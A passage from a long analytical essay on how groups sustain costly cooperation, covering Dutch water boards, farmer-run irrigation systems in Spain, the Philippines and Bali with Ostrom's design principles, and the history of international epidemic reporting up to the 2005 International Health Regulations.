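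In Groningen, the old labour duty was still in force when the Christmas flood of 1717 killed more than 2,000 people. Van Tielhof blames mainly this outdated arrangement, which left the farmers of the coastal villages to maintain sea defences that much of the province had come to depend on. Soens blames the embankment of salt marshes, which had acted as a buffer against the sea. Van Tielhof answers that the seventeenth-century marsh dikes were only low summer dikes, and that the real embankment came after the floods. If her dates are right, Soens's explanation is hard to sustain for 1717.

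Around 1700, heavy dike duties drove large numbers of farmers in the district of the Diemerdijk, near Amsterdam, to give up their land. The threat of losing a farm does little to motivate someone who can't afford to keep it. Each abandoned farm also left fewer farmers to share the cost.

Boards and villages also fought over who owed what. Rijnland and its neighbour Schieland disagreed about the dues for a waterway that ran through both territories. A 1391 settlement divided Alphen's payments between the two boards according to where each part of the waterway lay. By 1415 they needed another settlement, over dues from Alphen and three other villages for what appears to be the same waterway. In 1751 a quarrel between Appeltern and three nearby villages about a local cross-dike ended in a night-time fight in which one man died.

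Van Tielhof finds that many such conflicts dragged on under the Dutch Republic (1581–1795) because nobody could force the parties to compromise. Officials of the earlier Burgundian and Habsburg rulers had been better at helping them reach lasting solutions. The weakness of outside authority made Dutch agreements more durable, but it also meant that some agreements were never reached.

### The flood of 1953

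A storm surge in 1953 broke dikes across the south-west of the Netherlands. It killed 1,836 people, flooded 175,000 hectares and destroyed or damaged 50,000 houses. Havekes and van Dam consider the disaster partly human-made, because the dikes were too low and many sluices and gates did not close properly.

The Ministry of Water Management had known since the 1940s that the region's dikes were too low. Officials had written several reports proposing improvements, but the proposals did not win political support. On the night of the flood, a Saturday, the national broadcaster went off the air to observe the Sunday rest, although it had received reports from Scotland of enormous numbers of falling trees. Some officials missed telegrams and telephone calls because they had no connection to the alarm system, others because they were at parties. People in the area were also used to storm surges,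 and it was hard to tell which one would be dangerous.

The local boards were responsible for hundreds of kilometres of sea dike, and there were more than 300 boards in the province of Zeeland alone. Many dated from a time when the dikes were small, but the land had since sunk, and reclamation had narrowed the sea inlets, which made the water rise higher. Small boards could not afford the larger dikes they now needed and could not borrow for big works. Most would have failed their own inspections for lack of money, and inspections could not force them to do work they could not pay for.

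The state then designed and paid for the Delta Works, a series of huge barriers across the sea inlets, and the neglected reports helped it move quickly. The country also merged its water boards, including those in Zeeland, which now has one. The national total fell from 2,647 in 1950 to 21 in 2022.

Havekes and van Dam note that many people had wanted the mergers long before the 1953 flood, which strengthened their case. Another reason to merge came after 1970, when the boards also took on water quality and small boards could not afford sewage treatment plants.

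### The boards today

The modern boards still levy their own taxes. *Water Governance* (Havekes, Koster and colleagues, 2017), a booklet from the boards' association, reports that a household that owned its home paid them €321 on average in 2016. By 2022 the boards were collecting about €3.2 billion a year. They can spend this money only on water management, and they depend very little on the national budget. They also have their own bank, founded in 1954, which lends to them at low rates.

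Voting has changed more than the taxes have. Until well into the twentieth century, only farmers paid the boards' taxes, and farmers held most of the seats. A 1992 act opened the boards to all residents. By 2022, directly elected residents' representatives held the majority, while organisations of farmers, businesses and nature managers appointed the other seven to nine members. About half of the electorate voted in 2019. The elections take place on the same day as the provincial ones because few people would otherwise turn out. The boards still quote the old saying "interest, pay, say", which means that those with an interest in the water should pay for it, and those who pay should have a say.

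The boards manage 3,600 kilometres of the country's primary flood defences, but the state and the provinces set the standards for how strong these must be. They also supervise the boards and can annul their decisions. This arrangement addresses a weakness that the flood had exposed, since a board short of money can no longer settle for a lower dike.

Even so, the boards' independence is not entirely secure. In 2012 a new government proposed to remove them from the constitution and eventually merge them into larger regions. Two years later, the OECD praised Dutch water governance as a "global reference" in a study that the ministry and the boards had commissioned. The boards were still separate bodies in 2022.

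### Consensus or coercion?

The Dutch settle much of their economic policy through long consultation between organised interests, a practice they call the polder model. According to a popular story, they became good at compromise over the centuries because they had to maintain the dikes together or drown. In a 2013 book, Maarten Prak and Jan Luiten van Zanden connected modern consultation with the self-governing communities of the Middle Ages and the Dutch Republic. De Munck (2014) reviewed the book in *Mutations to the Polder Model* and doubted that the model is so old.

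The story should be true of the water boards if it is true anywhere. Soens tested it on late medieval Flanders in *Polders zonder poldermodel?*. He later summarized this research as showing that many boards were far from models of consultation, and that where landholders did have a say, it shrank from the late Middle Ages on. Van Tielhof reached a similar conclusion in a book covering 1200 to 1800. A Dutch journal asked four historians to discuss the book, and the introduction to their debate, *Consensus en conflict*, reported agreement that the "democratic" water board is a myth. Meetings moved from the sluice or the parish church to the town hall, and new rules kept out people with little land. Morera (2023), in *Water, Politics, and Society*, describes this as a drift towards aristocracy, linked to the growing role of money.

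Cost sharing was also compulsory. *Solidarity in water management* (2016) classifies the boards' traditional solidarity as compulsory and two-sided, where "two-sided" means that taking part served a common interest.

Soens nevertheless defends part of the old story. Medieval boards did involve many ordinary farmers, and he thinks they deserve the name "polder model". In his view, powerful outsiders then destroyed this model. Urban landlords pressed for reforms that suited their own kind of farming, and investors in new polders pushed out the people who had been using the land. He therefore distrusts accounts that treat centralisation as simply a sensible adaptation, and he suspects that van Tielhof's is one of them.

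She denies this, arguing that reform was always a choice and that landholders debated it as one. In 1611, for instance, owners at Putten insisted on keeping the stretches their forefathers had measured out to one another. New polders did not always ruin the weak, either. When investors drained lakes in North Holland, they valued the surrounding farmers' land plot by plot and paid the going price. She also prefers to call the boards self-governing rather than democratic, because people took part as landholders, not as citizens.

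Neither historian thinks common danger was enough by itself, and Rijnland's registers support them. A community that cooperated out of fear of the sea alone would not have had to banish its neighbours or dam their drains. But coercion was not enough either. Medieval rulers and large landowners could not have forced these works on an unwilling countryside, and the German reforms show how easily an imposed scheme could fail. Most plausibly, landholders broadly accepted the duty and the penalties, though each was still tempted to dodge his own share.

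### Survivorship bias

Most of what we know about the medieval boards comes from those that lasted long enough to leave an archive. This creates a risk of survivorship bias, which is drawing lessons from the survivors while overlooking the failures. Suppose 100 villages inspected their dikes and 100 did not, and the sea destroyed half of each group. A historian who found records only from the 50 surviving villages with inspections might conclude that inspections kept them dry, although the inspections made no difference.

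The archives also miss some successes. Soens mentions shared systems for flooding and draining river meadows, which often lasted for centuries but left few documents. Van Tielhof found her strongest examples of broad participation in villages in Gelderland that never set up a real water board. Formal boards may therefore look more necessary than they were.

Comparing long-lived water boards with the failures historians know about gives better evidence of why the boards lasted than studying any number of long-lived boards alone. Flemish landholders had proportional duties and inspections much like those further north, yet dozens of their parishes disappeared, so these features cannot have been sufficient. Morera describes another failure on the Bièvre, a small river in Paris that tanners and dyers had badly polluted. Residents along the river formed an association and signed an agreement in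 1673, but could not keep it going for long. The river improved only when the monarchy clarified the rules, which led to a decree in 1732. But the places also differed in their soil, markets and rulers, and there are too few cases to separate these causes.

A board could also survive for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its dikes. In 1795, after the French invasion, the new regime dissolved all administrative bodies, but the water boards carried on because their work seemed too important to leave undone. Zeeland's small boards lasted until 1953 with dikes that the ministry knew were too low. A weak board could last as long as a strong one until a large enough storm came.

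The Dutch record shows that landholders with conflicting interests could inspect and punish one another for centuries, often with only a weak state supporting them. We cannot use it to estimate how likely another group would be to succeed with the same rules, because nobody knows how many groups tried them and failed.

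## Field studies: farmer-run irrigation systems

Unlike a dike, which protects everyone behind it at once, a canal supplies its users one after another, so upstream farmers can leave downstream farmers short of water. But the upstream farmers seldom have enough labour to maintain the canal alone. Suppose it needs 100 days of labour a year and they can supply 60. If they leave the downstream farmers without water, those farmers have no reason to supply the other 40, and the canal silts up for everyone.

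Farmers have to solve the problem of sharing water together with the problem of maintaining the irrigation works. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that users who cannot agree on how to share the water may never manage to maintain the works. She drew on other researchers' fieldwork in places where farmers had done both for generations.

### Valencia: turns, guards and a weekly court

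Eight main canals around the Spanish city of Valencia carry water from the river Turia to about 16,000 hectares. More than 80% of the farms there are smaller than one hectare.

When water is plentiful, farmers take what they need. When it is short, as it usually is, they irrigate in a fixed order from the head of each side channel to the tail. On his turn, a farmer may take as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he hasn't opened his gate when the water arrives, he waits for the next round. If the water moves to another channel before everyone has irrigated, the next round starts where the last one stopped. In a severe drought, the crops that need water most get it first, and officials decide how long each farmer may irrigate.

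The rotation makes cheating easy to spot. The next farmer in line waits by his gate and notices if his neighbour runs over time, and the neighbour's presence stops him from starting early. Each canal also has guards, who answer to an elected official called the syndic, who must farm land on the canal himself.

Disputes go to a water court that meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral. The syndics of seven canals hear each case without lawyers and decide on the spot. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision. Many other farmers come to watch.

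The best evidence of how often farmers cheated comes from Castellón, a similar irrigated district whose surviving books record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42% of the offences, or roughly 200 a year, involved taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated that some 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal, which gives a recorded theft rate of 200 ÷ 25,000, or 0.8%. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even four times that rate would be only about 3%.

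The fines were a few pennies at most, although the rules allowed much larger ones. They varied with the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's ability to pay. Two-thirds of the people fined in a given year appear in the book only once. But one man accused others of theft five times in 1486 and faced thirteen such accusations himself.

Ostrom thought that heavily fining a usually honest farmer who stole water once to save his crop would only have caused resentment. *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, a study of the self-governing irrigators of Mula in south-eastern Spain, adds another reason why small fines can work. First offenders in Mula paid very little, and repeat offenders paid a lot. A farmer who stole in an ordinary week therefore could no longer steal for a small fine in the next drought, when he might badly need the water.

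Historians have since challenged the popular view that Valencia's peasants governed themselves under ancient rules. The city's water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, says that farmers handed the rules down orally from Arab times and wrote them down from the early eighteenth century. But *Not only peasants* (2017) cites written regulations for the Favara canal from 1446. It also notes that all three deputies whom the canal's users appointed in 1493 were knights and lords, and it rejects the idea that the communities were autonomous. Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, does find good evidence for local autonomy, but not for peasant membership, democracy or extreme stability.

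The medieval canals thus resembled the Dutch water boards, where large landowners also had much of the control. The criticism makes it harder to credit the low rate of theft to ordinary farmers acting without help from more powerful people, though it does not affect the records of fines.

### The zanjeras: rebuilding a dam every year

A zanjera is an irrigation society in Ilocos Norte, in the north-west of the Philippines. Nine zanjeras form a federation that depends on a single dam across the Bacarra-Vintar River. The dam is 100 metres long and is made of bamboo poles, banana leaves, sand and rock. The river destroys it every rainy season, in some years three or four times. Rebuilding it takes several hundred people about a week, and some of them have to drive the poles into the riverbed from boats in fast water.

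The federation divides the dam into seven sections, one for each work team. The five largest zanjeras send a team each, and the four smaller ones form two teams. Each team's section depends on the size of the team and how difficult the ground is. The teams can all see who is falling behind, and they compete with one another.

Each membership share in a zanjera carries one vote, a right to farm a certain amount of land and a duty to supply labour and materials. Many zanjeras began as a bargain between tenants and a landowner. The tenants built a canal to dry land and in return could farm part of it for as long as they maintained the system.

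These zanjeras also avoid the conflict between head and tail by giving every member a plot in each section of the land. In a dry year they can leave the bottom section without water, and everyone bears part of the loss. The officials receive plots at the tail as payment, so they have a personal reason to make sure water gets there.

Robert Siy, whose fieldwork Ostrom used, calculated that the holder of a full share owed an average of 53 days of work and meetings in 1980, ranging from 32 days in one zanjera to 86 in another. Because some families split a share, the average member owed about 39 days. Attendance was about 94%. Absentees owed fines, and only one of the nine zanjeras had serious trouble collecting them.

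Each zanjera's share of the water roughly matches its share of the work. The three zanjeras that contribute most supply 48% of the labour and materials and get 55% of the water, while the three that contribute least supply 22% and get 20%. Siy found that sending more water downstream would increase the total harvest without reducing the upstream one. But the zanjeras that gained water might then owe more labour than they could supply, which could put the whole arrangement at risk. When he asked farmers about their main irrigation problems, 65% named the yearly damage to the dam, and nobody complained about how the federation shared the water. Many downstream members also own land upstream, which probably helps explain the lack of complaints.

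### The subaks: pests as a reason to share

Balinese rice farmers belong to associations called subaks, which coordinate their planting through a network of water temples. Upstream farmers need their neighbours for pest control as well as labour. If adjoining fields lie fallow at the same time, rats, insects and plant diseases lose their habitat. Synchronised harvests keep pest losses to around 1%, compared with 50% or more when rice is always growing somewhere nearby. But farmers who plant at the same time also need water at the same time, and there may not be enough.

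*Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) reduces this to a game between an upstream and a downstream farmer, who each choose one of two planting dates. A full harvest is worth 1. The downstream farmer loses δ to water shortage if they plant on the same date, and each farmer loses ρ to pests if they plant on different dates.

| | Upstream harvest | Downstream harvest |
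|---|---|---|
| Same date | 1 | 1 − δ |
| Different dates | 1 − ρ | 1 − ρ |

The upstream farmer always prefers that both farmers plant on the same date. The downstream farmer agrees only if pests would do at least as much damage as the water shortage. Suppose the water shortage reduces a harvest of 1 by δ = 0.3, and pests reduce it by ρ = 0.5. If they plant together, the upstream farmer harvests 1 and the downstream farmer harvests 0.7. If either switched dates, that farmer's harvest would fall to 0.5. The temple only has to announce a date, because neither farmer gains by ignoring it.

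If the pests are milder and ρ is 0.25, the downstream farmer would rather plant at a different time from the upstream farmer and harvest 0.75. The upstream farmer still wants to plant at the same time, so whatever dates they choose, one of them will want to change. If both choose at random, their combined harvest averages 1.6, compared with 1.7 when the pests are worse. Worse pests can therefore increase the total harvest, although the downstream farmer's average falls from 0.725 to 0.7.

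The upstream farmer can also give his neighbour water in exchange for cooperation. If he gives enough to leave himself with 0.94 and his neighbour with 0.76, both do better than they would by choosing at random.

In 1998 researchers surveyed 150 farmers in ten subaks about whether pests or water shortages were the worse problem. Within each subak, farmers near the head split about evenly, while those in the middle and at the tail almost all said water. The contrast was clearer among six subaks that formed upstream and downstream pairs, where upstream farmers worried mostly about pests and downstream farmers about water, as the game assumes. Videotapes of meetings between subak heads also suggest that subaks synchronise more in years with many pests.

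In the 1970s, the government wanted to grow more rice and legally required farmers to plant new high-yielding varieties two or three times a year, which displaced the temple schedules. By 1977 the new rice covered 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali. District offices soon reported "chaos in the water scheduling" and soaring numbers of pests. A virus struck a variety that resisted the brown planthopper, and a fungus struck its replacement. Some areas lost nearly the whole crop, and output dropped sharply between 1982 and 1985. Farmers pressed for a return to coordinated planting, and the government now supports the temples' role in pest control.

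The schedule and the rice changed together, and Lansing and Miller note that high-yielding varieties tend to be much more vulnerable to pests, so the collapse can't be used to measure how much damage the loss of coordination did by itself. A simulation of 172 subaks separates the two effects by keeping the rice the same and changing only the pest damage. Each simulated subak copies the most successful of its four nearest neighbours. With few pests, hardly any subaks coordinate, but at present-day pest levels large blocks settle on the same schedule. In a later model by Lansing (2017), local adjustments of this kind can also bring a whole watershed close to its best possible harvest.

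### Ostrom's eight design principles

The rules of the long-lived systems differed so much that no single rule could explain why they lasted. Ostrom looked instead for features they shared and listed eight "design principles".

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | In Valencia, land irrigated before the Christian conquest of 1238 has a right to water, while other land has none or gets it only in times of plenty |
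| 2. Rules that suit local conditions, with duties in proportion to benefits | Alicante, which stores water behind a dam, auctions some of it by the hour, while Valencia uses a rotation |
| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | Each zanjera share carries a vote |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | Valencia's guards answer to an elected syndic |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Mula fined first offenders lightly and repeat offenders heavily |
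| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Valencia's court meets every Thursday |
| 7. The government respects the users' right to organise | Alicante shows the opposite: the crown took over its dam in 1739, and farmers could not choose the irrigation officials until about 1865 |
| 8. Several layers of organisation, for larger systems | Work teams belong to zanjeras, which belong to the federation |

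Ostrom called the list speculative and would not yet say that any of the principles was necessary. She thought they worked by supporting a conditional promise, in which each farmer obeys the rules as long as most others do. Guards catch cheats and reassure honest farmers that others aren't taking advantage of them.

How much cheating a group can tolerate depends on how much harm the cheating does. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the rules of its common forest. Witnesses kept quiet because they thought the trouble would pass, and the forest survived. In Shiwa, another Japanese village, a single farmer who broke a dike to steal water during a severe drought could have done far more damage. The guards were as tempted as everyone else, so all the men of the village patrolled together every night until the emergency was over.

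### How the principles fared in tests

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies published since Ostrom's book. They rated each study's support for her design principles from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.73 across all the studies and 3.92 across the 24 on irrigation. Most of the criticism came from nine purely theoretical works, which averaged 2.33.

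They also coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures where they could, and split three of the principles in two. Many accounts left out some features, so the totals vary.

| Feature | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
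| Duties in proportion to benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help to change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Several layers of organisation | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

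Every feature was more common among the successes, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for all but layers of organisation. The presence of monitors who answer to the users distinguished successes from failures especially well, while the right to organise did so poorly because most of the failures had it too.

These are correlations, and in some cases the causation may be reversed. One reviewed study covered 95 forest systems in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition. The study attributed this to villagers hiring guards when their forest is already in trouble. Researchers who know that a system succeeded may also look harder for the features that are supposed to explain its success.

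Counting features one at a time also shows little about how they work together. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases, including 24 irrigation systems, using the same eleven features. Successful cases had an average of 8.7 features and unsuccessful ones 4.3. Among irrigation systems, 30% of those with fewer than six features succeeded, compared with 86% of those with more than nine. No single feature was enough for success. The most important pair was rules that suit local conditions and duties that are proportional to benefits. Graduated sanctions further improved the odds of success.

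Only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information, and the combinations linked to success changed depending on whether Baggio and colleagues treated features with missing information as present or absent. Their measure of success also took account of equity and collective choice, which overlap with the principles, and this overlap may produce part of the correlation.

Direct comparisons between systems run by users and those run by officials would be more informative, but there are few examples here. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal. In Jylachitti, each household helped pay two guards, and the users supervised them. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, the users had no control over them, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study. The municipality had also banned villagers from collecting even fallen twigs, which custom had allowed.

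*Laoag Vintar Government Irrigation System*, from SES Library, reports that the government's Laoag-Vintar system, in the same province as the zanjeras, cannot get water to its southern end in the dry season. But several downstream zanjeras also lack the water for a second crop, so the comparison does not clearly favor the farmers. Their federation seems better at getting people to work together than at getting the most rice out of the water.

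### Objections and replies

Ostrom chose her long-lived cases because they had lasted, which risks the same survivorship bias as the Dutch archives. Her book also covers failures, and the reviews of 2010 and 2016 include many more, which partly addresses this problem. But researchers rarely write case studies of farmers who never managed to organise at all, so the recorded failures are probably the more promising attempts.

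Another objection is that the principles may work only in small groups of similar people. Ostrom acknowledged that the members of her long-lived groups did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity. Size may matter less than critics suppose. Sales Martínez, Ortega-Reig and Palau-Salvador report in *Expansión del regadío tradicional y control local* that about 13,000 owners collectively manage the Moncada canal near Valencia. Inequality may be harder to overcome, since it strongly affected cooperation in laboratory irrigation games. The 2010 review did not examine systems much larger than a community, so it does not show whether the principles hold for them.

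Some of the principles are also so general that they risk fitting any outcome. If a system collapses, a defender can say that its rules did not suit local conditions. The coding limits this problem somewhat, since five of the ten failures with information on this point did have suitable rules. Cox and colleagues recommend treating the principles as raising the odds of success, not guaranteeing it. That is more realistic, but it means that no single failure can refute them. New cases can more easily disprove claims about particular combinations of principles, like those in the 2016 study.

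In a deeper criticism, the political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that Ostrom's successful groups were, above all, communities of "mutually vulnerable actors", and that this explains why they could adopt the principles. If so, copying the rules may achieve little in groups whose members don't depend on each other. A study of 48 irrigation communities in south India found that farmers with closer ties to towns and markets generally cooperated less, possibly because they had other ways to make a living if the canal failed.

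## Historical record: epidemic surveillance between rival states

Governments cannot watch each other's hospitals the way a farmer in Valencia could watch his neighbour's irrigation gate from his own, so they often depend on the country where an outbreak starts to report it. The warning helps other countries, but the one that gives it may lose a lot of trade.

### The reporting problem

*Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests when SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, spread in 2003, and that the worldwide cost was about $40 billion. Some such losses come from government restrictions and others from travellers who decide to stay away, which no treaty can forbid. Neighbouring countries can suffer too, as when tourism fell across the whole of Africa after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

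Suppose that a state that announces an outbreak loses 10 in trade and receives foreign help worth 3, a net loss of 7. If it stays silent, it loses nothing unless the outbreak is discovered, in which case it loses 15 in trade and other countries' trust. On average, the state therefore loses less by staying silent whenever the probability of discovery is below 7 ÷ 15, or 47%. If the help were worth 8, that threshold would fall to 13%. Milder trade restrictions or a higher chance of discovery would also favour honesty.

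The example leaves out the harm the disease does at home, which gives a government another reason to act early. But officials often have to decide when there are only a few cases and the outbreak might still die out by itself. An AI developer, or any other company with an accident to disclose, faces a similar choice.

### Forty-one years to the first convention

States first tried to protect themselves separately. Dubrovnik introduced an early form of quarantine in the fourteenth century, according to *Vaccine Diplomacy*. Quarantine worked a little like Brooks's inner dike, since a port could hold ships offshore whatever other ports did. But it delayed trade, and each port had its own rules. In *International Sanitary Conferences from the Ottoman perspective (1851–1938)*, Ersoy, Gungor and Akpinar link nineteenth-century epidemics partly to steamships, railways and growing trade and pilgrimage,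 which carried infections faster.

In 1851 France hosted the first International Sanitary Conference in Paris to agree on common quarantine rules for shipping. Eleven or twelve states took part, depending on the account. Gavi's *Cholera and the inequitable origins of public health diplomacy* explains that both conflicting rules and outbreaks were expensive. The delegates drafted a convention, but only three states ratified it.

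Britain was the main obstacle because it feared for its trade. *Adrien Proust*, an article about a French doctor who attended several of the later conferences, describes how Britain and Austria argued in 1851 that quarantine was useless against cholera because the disease spread through the atmosphere and affected only people who were already poor or ill. The conferences between 1859 and 1874 achieved little. By the 1885 conference in Rome, the German scientist Robert Koch had identified the cholera bacillus, but the British still denied that ships from India might bring cholera to Europe, and they blocked any discussion of the disease's causes.

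The first binding convention, agreed at a conference in Venice in 1892, dealt mainly with cholera and with ships passing through the Suez Canal towards Europe, many of them British. *The past and present of pandemic management* describes how the delegates turned to bacteriological tests, steam sterilisation and medical inspections, which would reduce the need for long quarantines. The Italian delegate wanted a system with "the least possible interference with the freedom of communication and commerce".

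The Rome conference had shown that better science alone was not enough. Science probably helped more by providing new methods that lowered the cost of each unit of protection, c in the weakest-link example, than by settling the argument about cholera. A narrow agreement about one canal was also easier to accept than common rules for every port.

### A duty to notify

A convention signed in Dresden in 1893 added the central bargain, in which states agreed to notify one another of cholera and to limit the restrictions they placed on a country that reported it. A convention in 1897 dealt with plague, and later ones combined and extended the rules. In 1907, governments agreed to set up a permanent office in Paris to collect and circulate reports.

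The 1897 *International Sanitary Convention for preventing the introduction and spread of the Plague* already allowed a state to leave by giving notice, and it would still bind the others. A state that left no longer had duties under the convention, but it was still at risk of plague.

By 1926 the duty to notify covered plague, cholera, yellow fever, typhus and smallpox. That year's convention, in the US State Department's *Treaty Series No. 762*, describes notification as "of no value unless every Government be itself informed, in good time". A government cannot report a case that a village doctor or provincial official has hidden from it, and either may have reasons to hide it.

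The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, took over the system. Its 1951 rules covered six diseases, according to *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective*. WHO renamed them the International Health Regulations in 1969, and by 1981 they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The rules therefore did not cover a new disease until states agreed to add it.

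*Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control* describes the aim as the most protection against disease with the least interference in world traffic. In practice, states often did not report outbreaks, and they routinely imposed excessive restrictions on those that did, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. The two problems reinforced each other, because a government that expected a ban had a reason not to report, and neighbours that expected it to hide outbreaks had a reason to close their borders at the first rumour.

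### Smallpox and the superpowers

The eradication of smallpox was the major success of this period, and it depended on both the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed worldwide eradication to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states. The Assembly adopted the goal the next year, but the campaign was short of money until WHO expanded it in 1967.

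The Soviet Union supplied most of the donated smallpox vaccine, about 1.4 billion doses. Much of it was freeze-dried, so it could survive in hot countries without refrigeration. The United States supplied money, equipment and specialists, and ran a campaign in twenty countries of West and Central Africa. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the WHO programme from 1966. An American company provided a forked needle that allowed the same amount of vaccine to vaccinate about four times as many people.

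Mass vaccination was not enough to stop smallpox where people moved often or health workers missed some of them, so teams searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated everyone around them. This made prompt reports more valuable, and the campaign began to pay for them. By 1975 India was offering 1,000 rupees for news of a case. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. WHO offered $1,000 worldwide for reports in 1978, and the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

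Both superpowers had eliminated smallpox at home long before the expanded eradication campaign, but they still had to guard against its return. In the late 1960s, the United States was spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and border checks. The whole campaign cost roughly $300 million, and the countries with smallpox paid about two-thirds of that. In the Soviet Union, a traveller returning from India started an outbreak in Moscow around New Year 1960, and the authorities vaccinated millions of people.

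Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, since one infected country could force all the others to keep vaccinating. Neither superpower could get ahead by leaving smallpox in a third country, so g, the competitive gain from skimping, was close to zero. Smallpox was also unusually suitable for eradication because it had no animal host, most patients had an obvious rash, and one vaccination usually gave lasting protection. The cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how the same rivals would have handled a danger that one of them could profit from.

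### How the influenza network works

Influenza changes too quickly for a permanent vaccine. Since 1952 WHO has coordinated a network that tracks the viruses and chooses the strains for each new one:

1. Clinics take swabs from patients with flu-like illness and send them to a national influenza centre, a laboratory that WHO recognises.
2. The centre identifies the viruses and reports what it finds to WHO.
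3. It sends a selection of typical viruses, and any it cannot identify, to one of a small number of WHO collaborating centres. These include laboratories in Atlanta, London, Melbourne, Tokyo and Beijing.
4. The collaborating centres read the viruses' genes and test whether antibodies against the current vaccine strains still recognise them.
5. Experts compare the results and recommend strains, in February for the northern winter and in September for the southern one.
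6. Laboratories prepare versions of the strains that grow well, and manufacturers take about six months to produce the vaccine.

A government risks very little by reporting influenza honestly. Every country has influenza every year, so a report doesn't single any country out and rarely leads to a travel ban. Sharing viruses through the network also benefits a country, because it makes the vaccine more likely to match those viruses. But this benefit is worth much less to a country that can't afford the vaccine or can't get any in an emergency.

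### Indonesia and the 2011 Framework

Indonesia objected to this during the outbreaks of H5N1, a bird flu that killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Scientists feared the virus might begin to spread easily between people. After learning in late 2006 that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, the government stopped sending samples to the network. Siti Fadilah Supari, the health minister, argued that poor countries were giving away viruses and would then be unable to buy the vaccines made from them. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) cites Indonesia as a country that explicitly demanded vaccines in return for sharing.

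Withholding samples endangered Indonesians as well, because scientists could not check whether the virus was changing or whether existing vaccines would work against it. But withholding them gave the government bargaining power it would have lost once a pandemic began. After four years of talks, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

The Framework covers influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. Laboratories in the network share them freely with one another, but an outside company must sign a contract with WHO before receiving one. A vaccine manufacturer has to choose at least two commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced, reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The 10% is negotiable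 between 5% and 20%.

Companies that use the network also pay WHO every year, whether or not there is a pandemic. The Framework sets the total at half the network's running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010:

annual payment = 0.5 × $56.5 million ≈ $28 million

WHO divides this sum among manufacturers of vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests, taking account of their influenza sales. After deducting its administrative costs, it initially set aside 70% of the money for preparing countries, for example by improving their laboratories, and 30% for responding to a pandemic. The arrangement resembles the zanjeras' rule that each group's work should roughly match its share of the water.

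Manufacturers make these promises before a pandemic, when governments aren't yet competing for every dose. It is uncertain whether the promises will hold, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009 to test them, and a government might still block vaccine exports. A company that can make a vaccine from a published genetic sequence may never need a physical sample, and so may never have to sign a contract. Because the Framework covers only influenza, it gave poor countries no claim on COVID-19 vaccines, which rich countries largely bought up in advance.

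### SARS and the rules of 2005

The first known SARS cases occurred in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. China did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003, after WHO had heard rumours from other sources. In April a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had many more cases than the government admitted. China then dismissed its health minister and Beijing's mayor. The disease infected about 8,000 people in some thirty countries and territories and killed 774.

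*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* attributes China's early secrecy to fear of damaging its economy and foreign trade. It also argues that WHO's access to unofficial reports had weakened the incentive to hide outbreaks, because governments could no longer count on controlling the news.

The revised International Health Regulations, adopted in 2005, built on this. They require a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that might be an international emergency, even if nobody has identified the disease. WHO can also follow up reports from journalists, doctors and other unofficial sources, and ask the government to verify them. In terms of the earlier example, the new rules mainly raised p, the chance of exposure.

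The International Health Regulations did less to protect states that report outbreaks from travel and trade restrictions. Article 43 allows a state to go beyond WHO's advice only if its measures have a scientific basis and restrict international traffic no more than necessary. A state that seriously interferes with traffic must explain its reasons to WHO. But the regulations set no fines or other sanctions for a state that conceals an outbreak or imposes an unjustified ban. Amendments in 2024 added a committee to help states follow the rules rather than to punish them.

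*A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* notes that several states also ignored WHO's advice in 2009, when many critics thought its swine flu declaration had caused unnecessary fear. The same article reports that reviews of the 2014 Ebola epidemic suggested that better preparation and a faster, better coordinated response might have prevented most of its 11,000 deaths.

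### How honest reporters fared

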